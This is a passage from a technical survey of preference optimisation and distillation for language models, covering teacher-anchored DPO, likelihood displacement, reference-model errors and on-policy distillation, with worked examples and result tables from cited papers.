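Suppose the teacher writes a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. If the labels always favour the teacher's answer, a student that matches the teacher stays at 20%. If a verifier labels the pairs instead, with the teacher as the reference, cDPO's assumption that 10% of labels are wrong keeps the optimum finite. The right answer's odds against the wrong one are then 9^(1/beta) times the teacher's, so the student writes the right answer 69% of the time at beta 1 and 24% at beta 10. With the verifier's labels, beta controls the balance between correctness and imitation, as intended in the teacher-anchored objective.

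In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a student on pairs of this kind without using the teacher as the reference. Distillation data sets usually exclude a teacher's failed attempts, but the researchers kept them and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one for each of 53,000 mathematics problems. They counted a solution as correct only if both an answer-checking program and a Llama judge accepted it. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, first trained on 78,000 correct solutions.

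The REDI loss has no reference model or sigmoid. It raises the average log-probability per token of the correct solution and lowers that of the incorrect one, with a weight of 0.8 on the incorrect solution's term. A length-normalised preference loss becomes the version with equal weights on both terms as beta approaches zero. In that limit, every pair has the same weight, so a reference model can no longer influence training.

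| Training after three epochs of fine-tuning | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9 |
| DPO, fine-tuned student as reference | 47.2 |
| SimPO | 47.2 |
| REDI with equal weights | 47.7 |
| REDI with a weight of 0.8 on incorrect solutions | 48.3 |

Adding the pairs mattered more than the choice of loss. But part of the improvement over fine-tuning could come from extra training, since two more epochs on correct solutions alone raised the student's score to 45.8. REDI reached 49.5 when it started from that stronger student.

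REDI's lead over DPO was 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 on each score. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to DPO's anchor. On the MATH-500 benchmark, DPO peaked at about 82.3 with beta at 0.001 and 81.2 with beta at 0.01, after they tuned the learning rate for each. Training with the smaller beta was also more likely to collapse at high learning rates, while REDI could train safely at such a rate with a lower weight on incorrect solutions. The result shows that an anchor to a weak student can limit learning from correct solutions. An anchor to the teacher might not, since the teacher wrote both solutions in every pair, but the experiment didn't test this.

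Verified rewards can also guide distillation without preference pairs. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) notes that forward-KL distillation reinforces the teacher's actions whether or not they improve the student's result. Its method also accounts for each action's advantage under the student's own policy.

### One teacher answer and several student answers

Many tasks have no verifier, and having a strong model judge every student answer is expensive. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, ask the teacher for only one answer per prompt. The student writes several answers and scores them itself, with the teacher's answer in its prompt as a guide. The scores can be used to choose preference pairs for DPO. They can also be used in LDL-GRPO, which converts them into target probabilities for the whole group of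 answers and penalises the student for moving away from its fine-tuned checkpoint.

They compared this with two simpler methods that use a single teacher answer, either fine-tuning the student further on that answer or running DPO with it preferred to one student answer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each student won against GPT-4o, as judged by a large Qwen3 model, on geometry problems and one of two creative-writing tasks.

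| Second training stage | Geometry, Qwen2.5 7B | Geometry, Llama 3 8B | Writing, Qwen2.5 7B | Writing, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 57.3 |
| More fine-tuning on teacher answers | 67.8 | 60.8 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| DPO, teacher's answer beats student's | 45.7 | 39.7 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| DPO, student's ranking of its own answers | 63.3 | 63.3 | 57.3 | 66.3 |
| LDL-GRPO, same kind of scores | 72.4 | 63.8 | 58.8 | 67.8 |

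Kou and colleagues write that all the preference methods gave clear gains, but DPO on teacher-against-student pairs scored below the starting model in all four columns. On geometry it scored more than 20 points lower than fine-tuning on teacher answers alone, so the rejected answers may have lowered the score there. On writing, it scored higher than fine-tuning.

Ranking the student's own answers worked better on both tasks. The student wrote both answers in each pair, so the label couldn't simply reward the teacher's style. That bias could return, however, if the student ranks answers by how closely they resemble the teacher's. The method also depends on a small model judging its own answers well.

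### Choosing how to label the pairs

Before training, a developer who has both models' answers can check what the labels reward. They can grade a few hundred pairs for correctness or quality and count how often the preferred answer is better. They can also measure how well the label is predicted by length alone, or by which model wrote the answer. If either predicts the label almost perfectly, the student can lower its loss without learning anything about quality.

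With a verifier, the student's answer can be preferred when only the student is right, and pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong can be dropped. This weakens the link between which answer is preferred and which model wrote it. Adding pairs in which one model wrote both answers weakens it further. If a method always prefers the teacher's answer, comparing it with plain fine-tuning on the preferred answers shows whether the rejected ones help.

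| Source of the labels | What they reward | Signal left once the student matches the teacher | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answer always wins | Resemblance to the teacher | None | Teacher's answers, and its probabilities if it is the reference |
| Data set's answer always wins | Resemblance to the data | None, if the teacher wrote the data | An existing set of good answers |
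| Verifier | Correctness | Yes, while some answers are still wrong | Tasks with checkable answers |
| Strong judge | The judge's idea of quality | Yes, while the judge sees differences | A judgement for every candidate |
| Student as judge, with a teacher's answer as a guide | The student's idea of quality | Yes, but only as reliable as the student | One teacher answer per prompt |

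## Detecting probability that moves to answers outside the pairs

A student can match its teacher's margin on every training pair and still write almost nothing that the teacher would write. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so lowering both by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The lost probability moves to answers that appear in no pair, and this shift can't be detected from the loss or the margin.

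### A perfect margin without imitation

Suppose again that a teacher gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Every training pair compares A with B, and half the labels favour A and half favour B. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's log-probability margin between A and B equals the teacher's, which is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69.

A student with probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91 has exactly that margin, because dividing two probabilities by ten leaves their ratio unchanged. Its loss is as low as a perfect copy's, but it writes C 91% of the time, and KL(student ‖ teacher) is 1.80 nats. With beta at 10, the anchored objective would penalise this student by 18 points of reward. Raising beta in DPO has no effect here, because beta multiplies the difference between the student's and teacher's margins, which is zero.

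Evenly split labels therefore turn DPO into imitation only if comparisons connect all the answers. Adding pairs of B and C would reveal that this student differs from the teacher, since its margin for B over C is −3.4 and the teacher's is 1.1. No data set can connect all the answers a language model might write.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one constraint on two unknowns. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01, beta is 1, and the labels favour the first answer ten to one. The loss is lowest when the preferred answer is 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints 0.0002 for the last number, which gives a ratio of only five.)

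*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) splits the DPO loss into two terms. The first raises the log-probability of answers that win more than half their comparisons and lowers that of the others. The second, which needs no labels, penalises differences between answers' log-ratios to the reference. Computed over all possible answers, the second term would hold the student near the reference, but ordinary DPO computes it only within the labelled pairs. In the example, A and B both have a log-ratio of −2.30 and C has one of 2.21, but the loss does not penalise this difference because it never compares A or B with C.

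### How both answers lose probability

Let g+ and g− be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities with respect to the student's weights. A small DPO step moves the weights in the direction g+ − g−, which changes the log-probabilities in these proportions:

preferred answer: |g+|² − g+·g−

rejected answer: g+·g− − |g−|²

margin: |g+ − g−|²

The margin's change is a square, so it is never negative. The preferred answer still loses probability if g+·g− is larger than |g+|², which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. If g+ is (1, 0) and g− is (2, 1), the preferred answer's log-probability changes by −1, the rejected answer's by −3 and the margin by +2. The reference model affects only the size of the step, so using a teacher as the reference does not stop the preferred answer from losing probability.

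Answers that share most of their tokens are a concern because tokens before the first difference contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel, so the loss does nothing to keep them probable. After that difference, the same token may appear in both answers following slightly different text, and the loss raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other. An early account, *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024), attributed the problem to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning few tokens need to change to turn one answer into the other.

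*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in preferred answers' log-probability and showed that it doesn't require long answers or many pairs. The researchers fine-tuned three models to respond to a statement with one token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

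| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Lowest | Among the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | yes, and Yes after a space |

In the last row the probability went to other spellings of the same word, which is harmless, but in the other rows some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. A model represents each output token as a vector, and the update shifts probability towards tokens whose vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of their shared meaning, and what remains can align with "Yes".

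For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. To compute it, they sum the model's internal activations over each answer, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. The score has the same form as g+·g− − |g+|², the expression in the condition for a fall. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred answers' log-probabilities fell more on higher-scoring pairs and rose on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance did not predict the falls, so sharing tokens matters less than having similar internal representations.

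The most serious result came from safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Refusal rates on the test prompts dropped similarly.

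*Smaug* and *Unintentional Unalignment* focus on pairs of similar answers, but very unlikely rejected answers can also cause problems. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Suppose that at one position in a rejected answer, the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rejected token is the one at 0.01. A small step that directly adjusts the output scores to lower that token's log-probability also lowers the middle token's, about 40% as fast, and raises only the top token's. Repeated over many positions, this concentrates probability on whatever the student already wrote most often.

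### When a fall is harmful

A falling log-probability is not in itself a sign of damage. A 300-token answer might have a log-probability of −200, which is a probability of about 10^−87, so if it falls to −220, only a negligible amount of probability moves to other answers. The fall matters because it usually extends to similar answers, which together can hold a lot of probability.

Probability that leaves the pairs sometimes moves to better answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, simulated 100 answers whose rewards depended on 16 shared features, and left the best answer out of the pairs. Both DPO and reinforcement learning lowered the preferred answers' average log-probability while raising the best answer's. In a second simulation, the answers shared no features, so the pairs contained no information about the answers outside them. DPO still moved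 probability to those answers, regardless of their quality.

Later experiments confirm that displacement is common, and one suggests that it rarely reverses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the log-probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers could fall in a 410-million-parameter model trained on dialogue. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports that all the tracked answers to coding prompts became less likely while the student's most probable output became more likely. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs. Among the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in every later epoch. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's 51.8%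 of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, strengthens the anchor on an answer as that answer's probability falls. SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, which is better than DPO after four epochs but no better than DPO stopped after one.

### Degenerate optima and reward distillation

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) asked which policies minimise the DPO loss if training continues indefinitely. They assume that each answer appears in only one pair and that the student can set every answer's probability separately. With one-sided labels, the loss then keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows, whatever the value of beta. It approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities approach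 zero and the preferred answers' probabilities stay above some positive value, however small. The student can therefore put nearly all its probability on answers outside the data.

A model that draws each word independently and ignores order can illustrate where the probability might go. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "dog", all equally likely at first, and it is trained on a pair in which "the cat sat" is preferred to "the dog sat". Training raises the score of "cat", lowers that of "dog" and leaves the other two unchanged.

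| Change in the scores of "cat" and "dog" | Margin | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| +0.69 and −0.69 | 1.4 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| +2 and −2 | 4.0 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |

The preferred answer gains probability at first and then loses it, while the margin keeps rising. A real language model takes context into account, so it won't necessarily end up repeating one word, but *ACPO* (2026) found the same early gain and later decline when training vision-language models with DPO.

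Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate reward model on the pairs, which gives every answer a finite score. The student then learns to match the differences between those scores:

loss = average of [reward gap − beta × (student's margin − reference model's margin)]²

A more cautious version trains several reward models, fits the student to whichever is closest to its current implicit reward, and adds a KL(reference ‖ student) penalty. On a dialogue data set, this version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Its advantage was clearer on summaries when the researchers selected training pairs so that short answers were preferred more often than they were by the evaluator.

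Matching reward gaps prevents infinite margins, but it doesn't stop probability from moving to C in the three-answer example. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the student that writes C 91% of the time still has zero loss. Fisch and colleagues' proof that distillation finds the right policy requires the pairs to cover every possible answer. With limited pairs, only the added KL penalty keeps the probabilities themselves close to the reference.

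### What each remedy constrains

The simplest remedy adds a supervised term, alpha times the negative log-probability of the preferred answer, to the DPO loss. Alpha is hard to set. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that when alpha is 1 and beta is 0.1, the supervised push on the preferred answer is at least ten times DPO's, and its share grows as the DPO weight shrinks. If the teacher wrote the preferred answers, the method is then mostly ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, the supervised term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusals more.

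DPO-Positive, the method proposed in *Smaug*, intervenes only when the preferred answer is less probable than under the reference. It subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function:

loss = average of −log σ(beta × [difference in margins − lambda × shortfall])

The shortfall is how far, in nats, the student's log-probability for the preferred answer is below the reference model's, or zero if it isn't below. Cho and colleagues object that the loss can still approach zero if the rejected answer's probability vanishes, since an infinite margin outweighs any finite penalty. DPO-Positive also failed in a simulation of the restricted student by Gopalan and colleagues, where unbalanced pairs left the best answer least likely. If the reference is a separate teacher, many answers may have a shortfall before training begins, and the penalty then pulls the student up towards the teacher. (*Boosting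 Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the abbreviation DPOP for an unrelated method.)

Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the student can lower its loss by suppressing the rejected answer. They replace the student's probability for that answer with a mixture of the student's and the reference model's probabilities, so the value used in the loss can't fall to zero. For a single pair, they prove that the preferred answer always keeps at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the reference model, provided the student starts as a copy of that model and every step lowers the loss.

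Asadi and colleagues add a penalty when the sum of the two log-probabilities in a pair differs from its value under the reference. DPO constrains only the margin between them. The sum and the margin together determine both log-probabilities, so the penalty removes the remaining freedom within the pair. The student in the three-answer example would be penalised because its sum is 4.6 nats below the teacher's. With a realistic number of possible answers, though, a student could match the teacher on both answers in a pair and differ on all the others.

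Guo and colleagues avoid this by treating all the unlabelled answers as one combined answer, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. This takes almost no extra computation, while they estimate that generating text is 10 to 100 times slower than training on it. But when the labelled answers are long, the combined answer's probability is almost exactly one under both models. It can then anchor the labelled answers' log-probabilities, but it can't be used to detect how probability moves among the unlabelled ones.

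An explicit KL penalty on the student's own samples detects probability that moves to answers outside the pairs. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds this penalty to DPO. It requires generating new answers during training, but no new labels or reward model. The table gives results for summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | DPO, win rate | HyPO, win rate | DPO, KL from reference | HyPO, KL from reference |
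|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

If the reference is a teacher, HyPO's added term is on-policy distillation. In the three-answer example, the student would write C in 91% of its samples, and the term would penalise each of those by 2.2 nats. HyPO is therefore the most direct remedy when the aim is imitation, although Song and colleagues tested it only with the student's starting checkpoint as the reference.

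Filtering changes the data instead of the loss. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and DPO then raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell. Scoring takes only one forward pass over the data, so the main drawback is that the developer discards 85% to 95% of the pairs.

If probability has moved to C, collecting new pairs during training puts C in the data, because the student will write it and a judge can then mark it as worse. Rejected answers that the student is likely to write also cause less squeezing. Sampling from the student only once, before training, is not enough. Razin and colleagues built their pairs that way, and training on them still reduced refusals. For stored pairs, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* suggests fine-tuning the student on both answers before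 DPO, which makes the rejected ones less unlikely and takes less work than collecting new pairs.

| Remedy | What it constrains | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | Preferred answer's log-probability | Most answers outside the pairs | Tuning a sensitive weight |
| DPO-Positive | Preferred answer's fall below the reference | Unlimited suppression of the rejected answer | One extra setting |
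| Penalty on the pair's sum | Both answers' log-probabilities | Answers outside the pairs | One extra setting |
| Reward distillation without a KL term | Size of the margin | Both answers falling together | Training a reward model |
| KL on fresh samples | Everything the student often writes | Teacher's answers that the student rarely writes | Generating text during training |
| Filtering similar pairs | Which pairs affect the student | Displacement from the remaining pairs | Most of the data |
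| New pairs during training | Answers the student currently writes | Whatever the judge misses | Generating and judging text |

### What to log during a run

A developer should choose a few hundred held-out pairs and a separate set of prompts before training, then measure the following at every checkpoint.

1. Record the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately, both in total and per token. *ACPO* compared three methods that all reached a margin of about 27 in implicit reward, although their preferred answers had gained very different amounts. Many training programs log implicit rewards, which must be divided by beta to give nats. At beta 0.01, a fall of 0.2 in the logged reward is a fall of 20 nats.
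2. Compare each log-probability with its value before training, not with a separate teacher's, and look at the whole distribution as well as the average.
3. Estimate KL(student ‖ reference) from the student's own answers to the prompts. With a separate teacher, do the same for the student's starting checkpoint, and track the student's log-probability for answers the teacher wrote. A fall in the latter reveals teacher answers that the student has stopped writing.
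4. Read some of the sampled answers, and measure their length, repetition and quality. For safety training, include the refusal rate.

The patterns below assume that the margin is rising and the student started as the reference.

| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | KL on the student's samples | Sampled answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | Levels off | Improve | Training is working as intended |
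| Fall | Fall further | Levels off | Improve or stay as good | Probability is moving to similar or better answers |
| Fall | Fall further | Keeps rising | Get worse or change meaning | Harmful displacement |
| Rise | Rise less | Rises a little | Adopt the style of the pairs | The student is learning what both answers share |
| Barely change | Fall slightly | Keeps rising | Change noticeably | The main change is outside the pairs |

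With a separate teacher, the warning sign is that the student's margin approaches the teacher's while KL(student ‖ teacher) stays high. On-policy distillation, or a KL term on fresh samples, addresses that divergence directly.

If displacement is harmful, the developer should return to the last checkpoint with good samples instead of waiting for the preferred answers to recover. Before restarting, the developer should check whether the pairs with the largest falls in probability contain two answers of the same kind, such as two refusals. Removing those pairs takes less compute than generating text throughout the next run.

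## Handling a reference model that is wrong

The reference model's mistakes affect both how DPO trains a student and the final model it produces. A reference can rank the two answers in a pair the wrong way round, or almost never write the good answer. A teacher can misjudge text that the student wrote, and a model meant to stand in for trusted people can imitate them badly. The remedies sometimes conflict, because a looser anchor lets the student learn both good and bad answers that the reference rarely writes.

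### The reference ranks a pair wrongly

Suppose the reference model's margin on a pair is −3, which makes the rejected answer 20 times as probable as the preferred one. The student starts as a copy of the reference, and training raises its margin to −1. The rejected answer is still 2.7 times as probable under the student, but the student's margin is now 2 nats above the reference's, so at beta 1 the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

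A larger beta makes the problem worse. At beta 10 the weight would be about two in a billion, while at beta 0.1 it would still be 0.45. A small beta helps less on long answers, whose margins can be tens of nats. With a reference margin of −30 and a student margin of −10, the weight at beta 0.1 is again 0.12. With a separate teacher, a pair that the student ranks wrongly can have a weight this low before training starts.

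With a strong anchor, the student can keep the reference's wrong ranking even after perfect training. At beta 1, 90% agreement among labellers adds only 2.2 nats to the reference's margin of −3, so the optimal student still has a margin of −0.8. More than 95% of labellers would have to agree for the optimal student to favour the better answer. At beta 0.1, 90% agreement adds 22 nats, so the optimal student ranks the answers correctly and the fading weight only slows training.

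In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a reference model's ranking errors persist after training. On one data set, four popular models trained with DPO or RLHF gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. At the optimum of their training objectives, the typical figure would have been 93% to 99%. Chen and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on dialogue preferences. When its validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

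A student ranks a pair correctly only once the pair's loss is at or below −log σ(beta × c), where c is how far, in nats, the reference favours the worse answer. If beta × c is 1, the loss must fall from its usual starting value of 0.69 to 0.31. If beta × c is 3, it must fall to 0.05, and by then the pair's weight is only about 0.05.

Some of these wrong rankings reflect length more than quality. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their log-probabilities. When Chen and colleagues divided the log-probabilities by length, the same four models ranked 53% or 54% of the pairs correctly. In their DPO run, as in the beta sweeps, ranking accuracy kept rising after answer quality had begun to fall.

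### Ignoring the reference when it disagrees with the label

Yuan and colleagues propose Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), which replaces the reference model's margin with zero whenever it is negative:

HyPO loss = average of −log σ(beta × [student's margin − max(0, reference model's margin)])

In the first example, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. Pairs that the reference ranks correctly get the same weight as in DPO, and training takes about the same time. (The HyPO of Song and colleagues, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples, is an unrelated method.)

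The cleanest test compared HyPO with DPO on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, using the same reference model and settings for both. The model trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores from the larger experiments, which compared HyPO with DPO, DPO with an updated reference, and SimPO, which uses no reference.

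| Student | DPO | SimPO | Updated reference | Full HyPO recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

The full recipe also uses a model already trained with SimPO as its reference and requires an extra 10 nats of margin on every pair. On the Llama models, it beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across length-corrected and raw scores. Without these two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so about half of the improvement came from the change to the reference margin. That change would still be needed with a stronger reference, because even the SimPO-trained model gave about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs a negative margin.

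HyPO assumes that the label is right whenever it disagrees with the reference model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may amplify label noise, since a good reference will often disagree with a mistaken label.

HyPO also weakens imitation, which is a problem when the reference is a teacher. With evenly split labels, DPO would match the student's margins to the teacher's. HyPO drops the teacher's margin for whichever label contradicts it, so the student's margin would be only half the teacher's. A teacher with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would produce a student with 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The original margins are therefore better for a developer who wants a faithful copy.

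Training logs often include the share of pairs on which the student's margin exceeds the reference's. If that share rises while the share with a positive student margin barely moves, the student is probably keeping the reference's rankings. The next step is to read the pairs with the most negative reference margins and remove any that are mislabelled. If the preferred answer is longer, the per-token margin can be used to check whether length alone makes the reference margin negative. HyPO or a smaller beta makes sense for the pairs that remain.

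### The reference almost never writes the good answer

The formula for the optimum implies that raising an answer's odds from one in a million to even takes a reward gap of 13.8 × beta. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 53% of people would have to prefer the rare answer at beta 0.01, 80% at beta 0.1, and all but one in a million at beta 1.

If the reference model gives the preferred answer zero probability, no reward can raise that probability. The reference model's margin for the pair is then minus infinity, so DPO gives the pair zero weight. HyPO would restore the weight, but only if the good answer appears in some training pair, and it probably doesn't if the reference model also wrote the training answers.

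Theorists call this second requirement coverage, meaning how well the data represents the answers another policy would write. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs a very strong form of coverage when the reference supplies the data. For every policy the student might become, the reference must give each answer at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives it.

A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the reference model generates two answers equally often and never generates a third, and all three have the same reward. The best policy is then the reference. A student with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 has implicit rewards within about 0.02 × beta of the true values for both answers in the data. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so its score on the anchored objective is minus infinity.

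Online RLHF needs less coverage because it applies the KL penalty to the student's own samples. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained policy stays within 2R/beta nats of the reference, and the data only has to cover policies within that distance. This can still be a lot to cover, since the distance is 20 nats when scores lie between −1 and 1 and beta is 0.1. Song and colleagues' method adds the same penalty to DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 8B model scored 30.7 with this method and 28.4 with DPO. The penalty discourages the student from moving to uncovered answers but can't supply a good answer that is missing.

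*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives a weaker requirement for a version of DPO that deliberately underestimates reward gaps. The data has to cover only the best policy. The number of samples needed grows with the ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability in the data, averaged over the answers the best policy writes. If the best policy writes an answer half the time and the data contains it once in a million, that answer alone adds 250,000 to the average. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the size of the largest reward.

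Collecting new pairs during training can speed up learning. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that, in the worst case, a method limited to pairs from the initial model needs 100 times as many labels to make its error ten times smaller. For the same improvement, on-policy DPO needs only a fixed number of extra rounds of the same size. Each round trains the student to write good answers more often, which makes the next round's labels more informative. The proof assumes exact Bradley–Terry labels and a simple family of policies that includes the optimal one.

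The first round still has to be large enough to contain some good answers. Earlier results cited by Kim and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method that starts from the initial model can avoid this requirement, even if it collects new samples. But the offline bound depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the pairs, so a stronger teacher or a person can supply answers that the student would take a very long time to find.

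Adding good answers to the preference pairs improves the data, but training still anchors the student to the same reference model. The developer can fine-tune the student on good answers first and use the resulting checkpoint as the reference, or lower beta to weaken the anchor. To see whether either is necessary, they can sample 300 answers from the reference to each of several hard prompts and count the good ones. If there are none for a prompt, the true rate is probably below 1%. The log-probability of one known good answer is less informative, because any single long answer is improbable even if the reference often gives good answers.

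### The teacher misjudges the student's text

On-policy distillation relies on a teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not write and might never have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a run that worked with one that failed. In the successful run, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to the student's starting checkpoint. In the failed run, Qwen3-4B taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had received only pretraining. The table gives results on three years of AIME problems.

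| Model | Correct | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The loss fell smoothly in both runs and so did not reveal the problem, but the problem was visible before training. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained students' answers by the average log-ratio of teacher to student. With the JustRL teacher, answers near the top were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, they were longer, more repetitive and almost never correct, although Qwen3-4B rarely writes such text.

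A plausible explanation is that repetitive text is easy to predict. A teacher would seldom start repeating itself, but once the student has started, the teacher also gives the next repetition a high probability. The KL divergence over whole answers would penalise the student for starting, but token-by-token training doesn't account for how one token affects the rest of the answer. The student therefore gets one small penalty and then good scores for thousands of tokens.

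Excluding answers that reached the length limit from the loss reduced the damage. Average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2% with the 4-billion-parameter teacher and from 10.5% to 13.1% with a 30-billion-parameter one, but only from 10.4% to 10.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Starting from a fine-tuned student avoided the collapse and reached 16.4% with the smallest teacher, though some of that lead is because the student was already stronger.

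Even successful distillation did not teach the student to solve new problems. The initial student solved 73 of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 65 and 63 for students distilled from two teachers. The initial student had extra attempts at some problems, so the drop may not be real. But the distilled students solved no problems that the initial student had not also solved, which is consistent with a method that can reinforce only what the student already writes.

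### Good teachers can give bad advice

A teacher's suggestion can be correct and still hurt a student that can't continue correctly from it. *When to Follow the Teacher* tested this on 512 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter student. It replaced one token in each answer with the teacher's most probable token, at the point where the two models disagreed most, and let the student finish from there. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Replacing a token at a random position instead did so in 6.9% and 8.0% of cases, respectively.

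The paper also proves that a small step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward. Suppose a problem has an easy method and a hard one. The student uses the hard method 10% of the time. It succeeds 10% of the time with the hard method and 60% with the easy one, so its overall success rate is 55%. The teacher always uses the hard method and succeeds 90% of the time. If the student moves a tenth of the way towards the teacher, both in how often it uses the hard method and in how often it succeeds with it, its overall success rate falls to 52%. The rate doesn't return to 55% until the student has moved about halfway.

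Adding a task reward doesn't always prevent this, because the imitation term still pushes the student towards the hard method. *When to Follow the Teacher* proposes a remedy, AOPD, that uses the reward to decide which of the teacher's suggestions to follow. If the student's answer is right, training raises the probability of the student's tokens, especially those to which the teacher also gives high probability, and lowers the probability of the teacher's alternatives. If the answer is wrong, both changes reverse.

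A student trained using AOPD with a 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 35.0% of problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 32.6% for the better of two ordinary distillation methods and 25.0% for KDRL. But when one student used itself as the teacher under AOPD, its score on a set of 50 biology questions fell from 36% to 32%.

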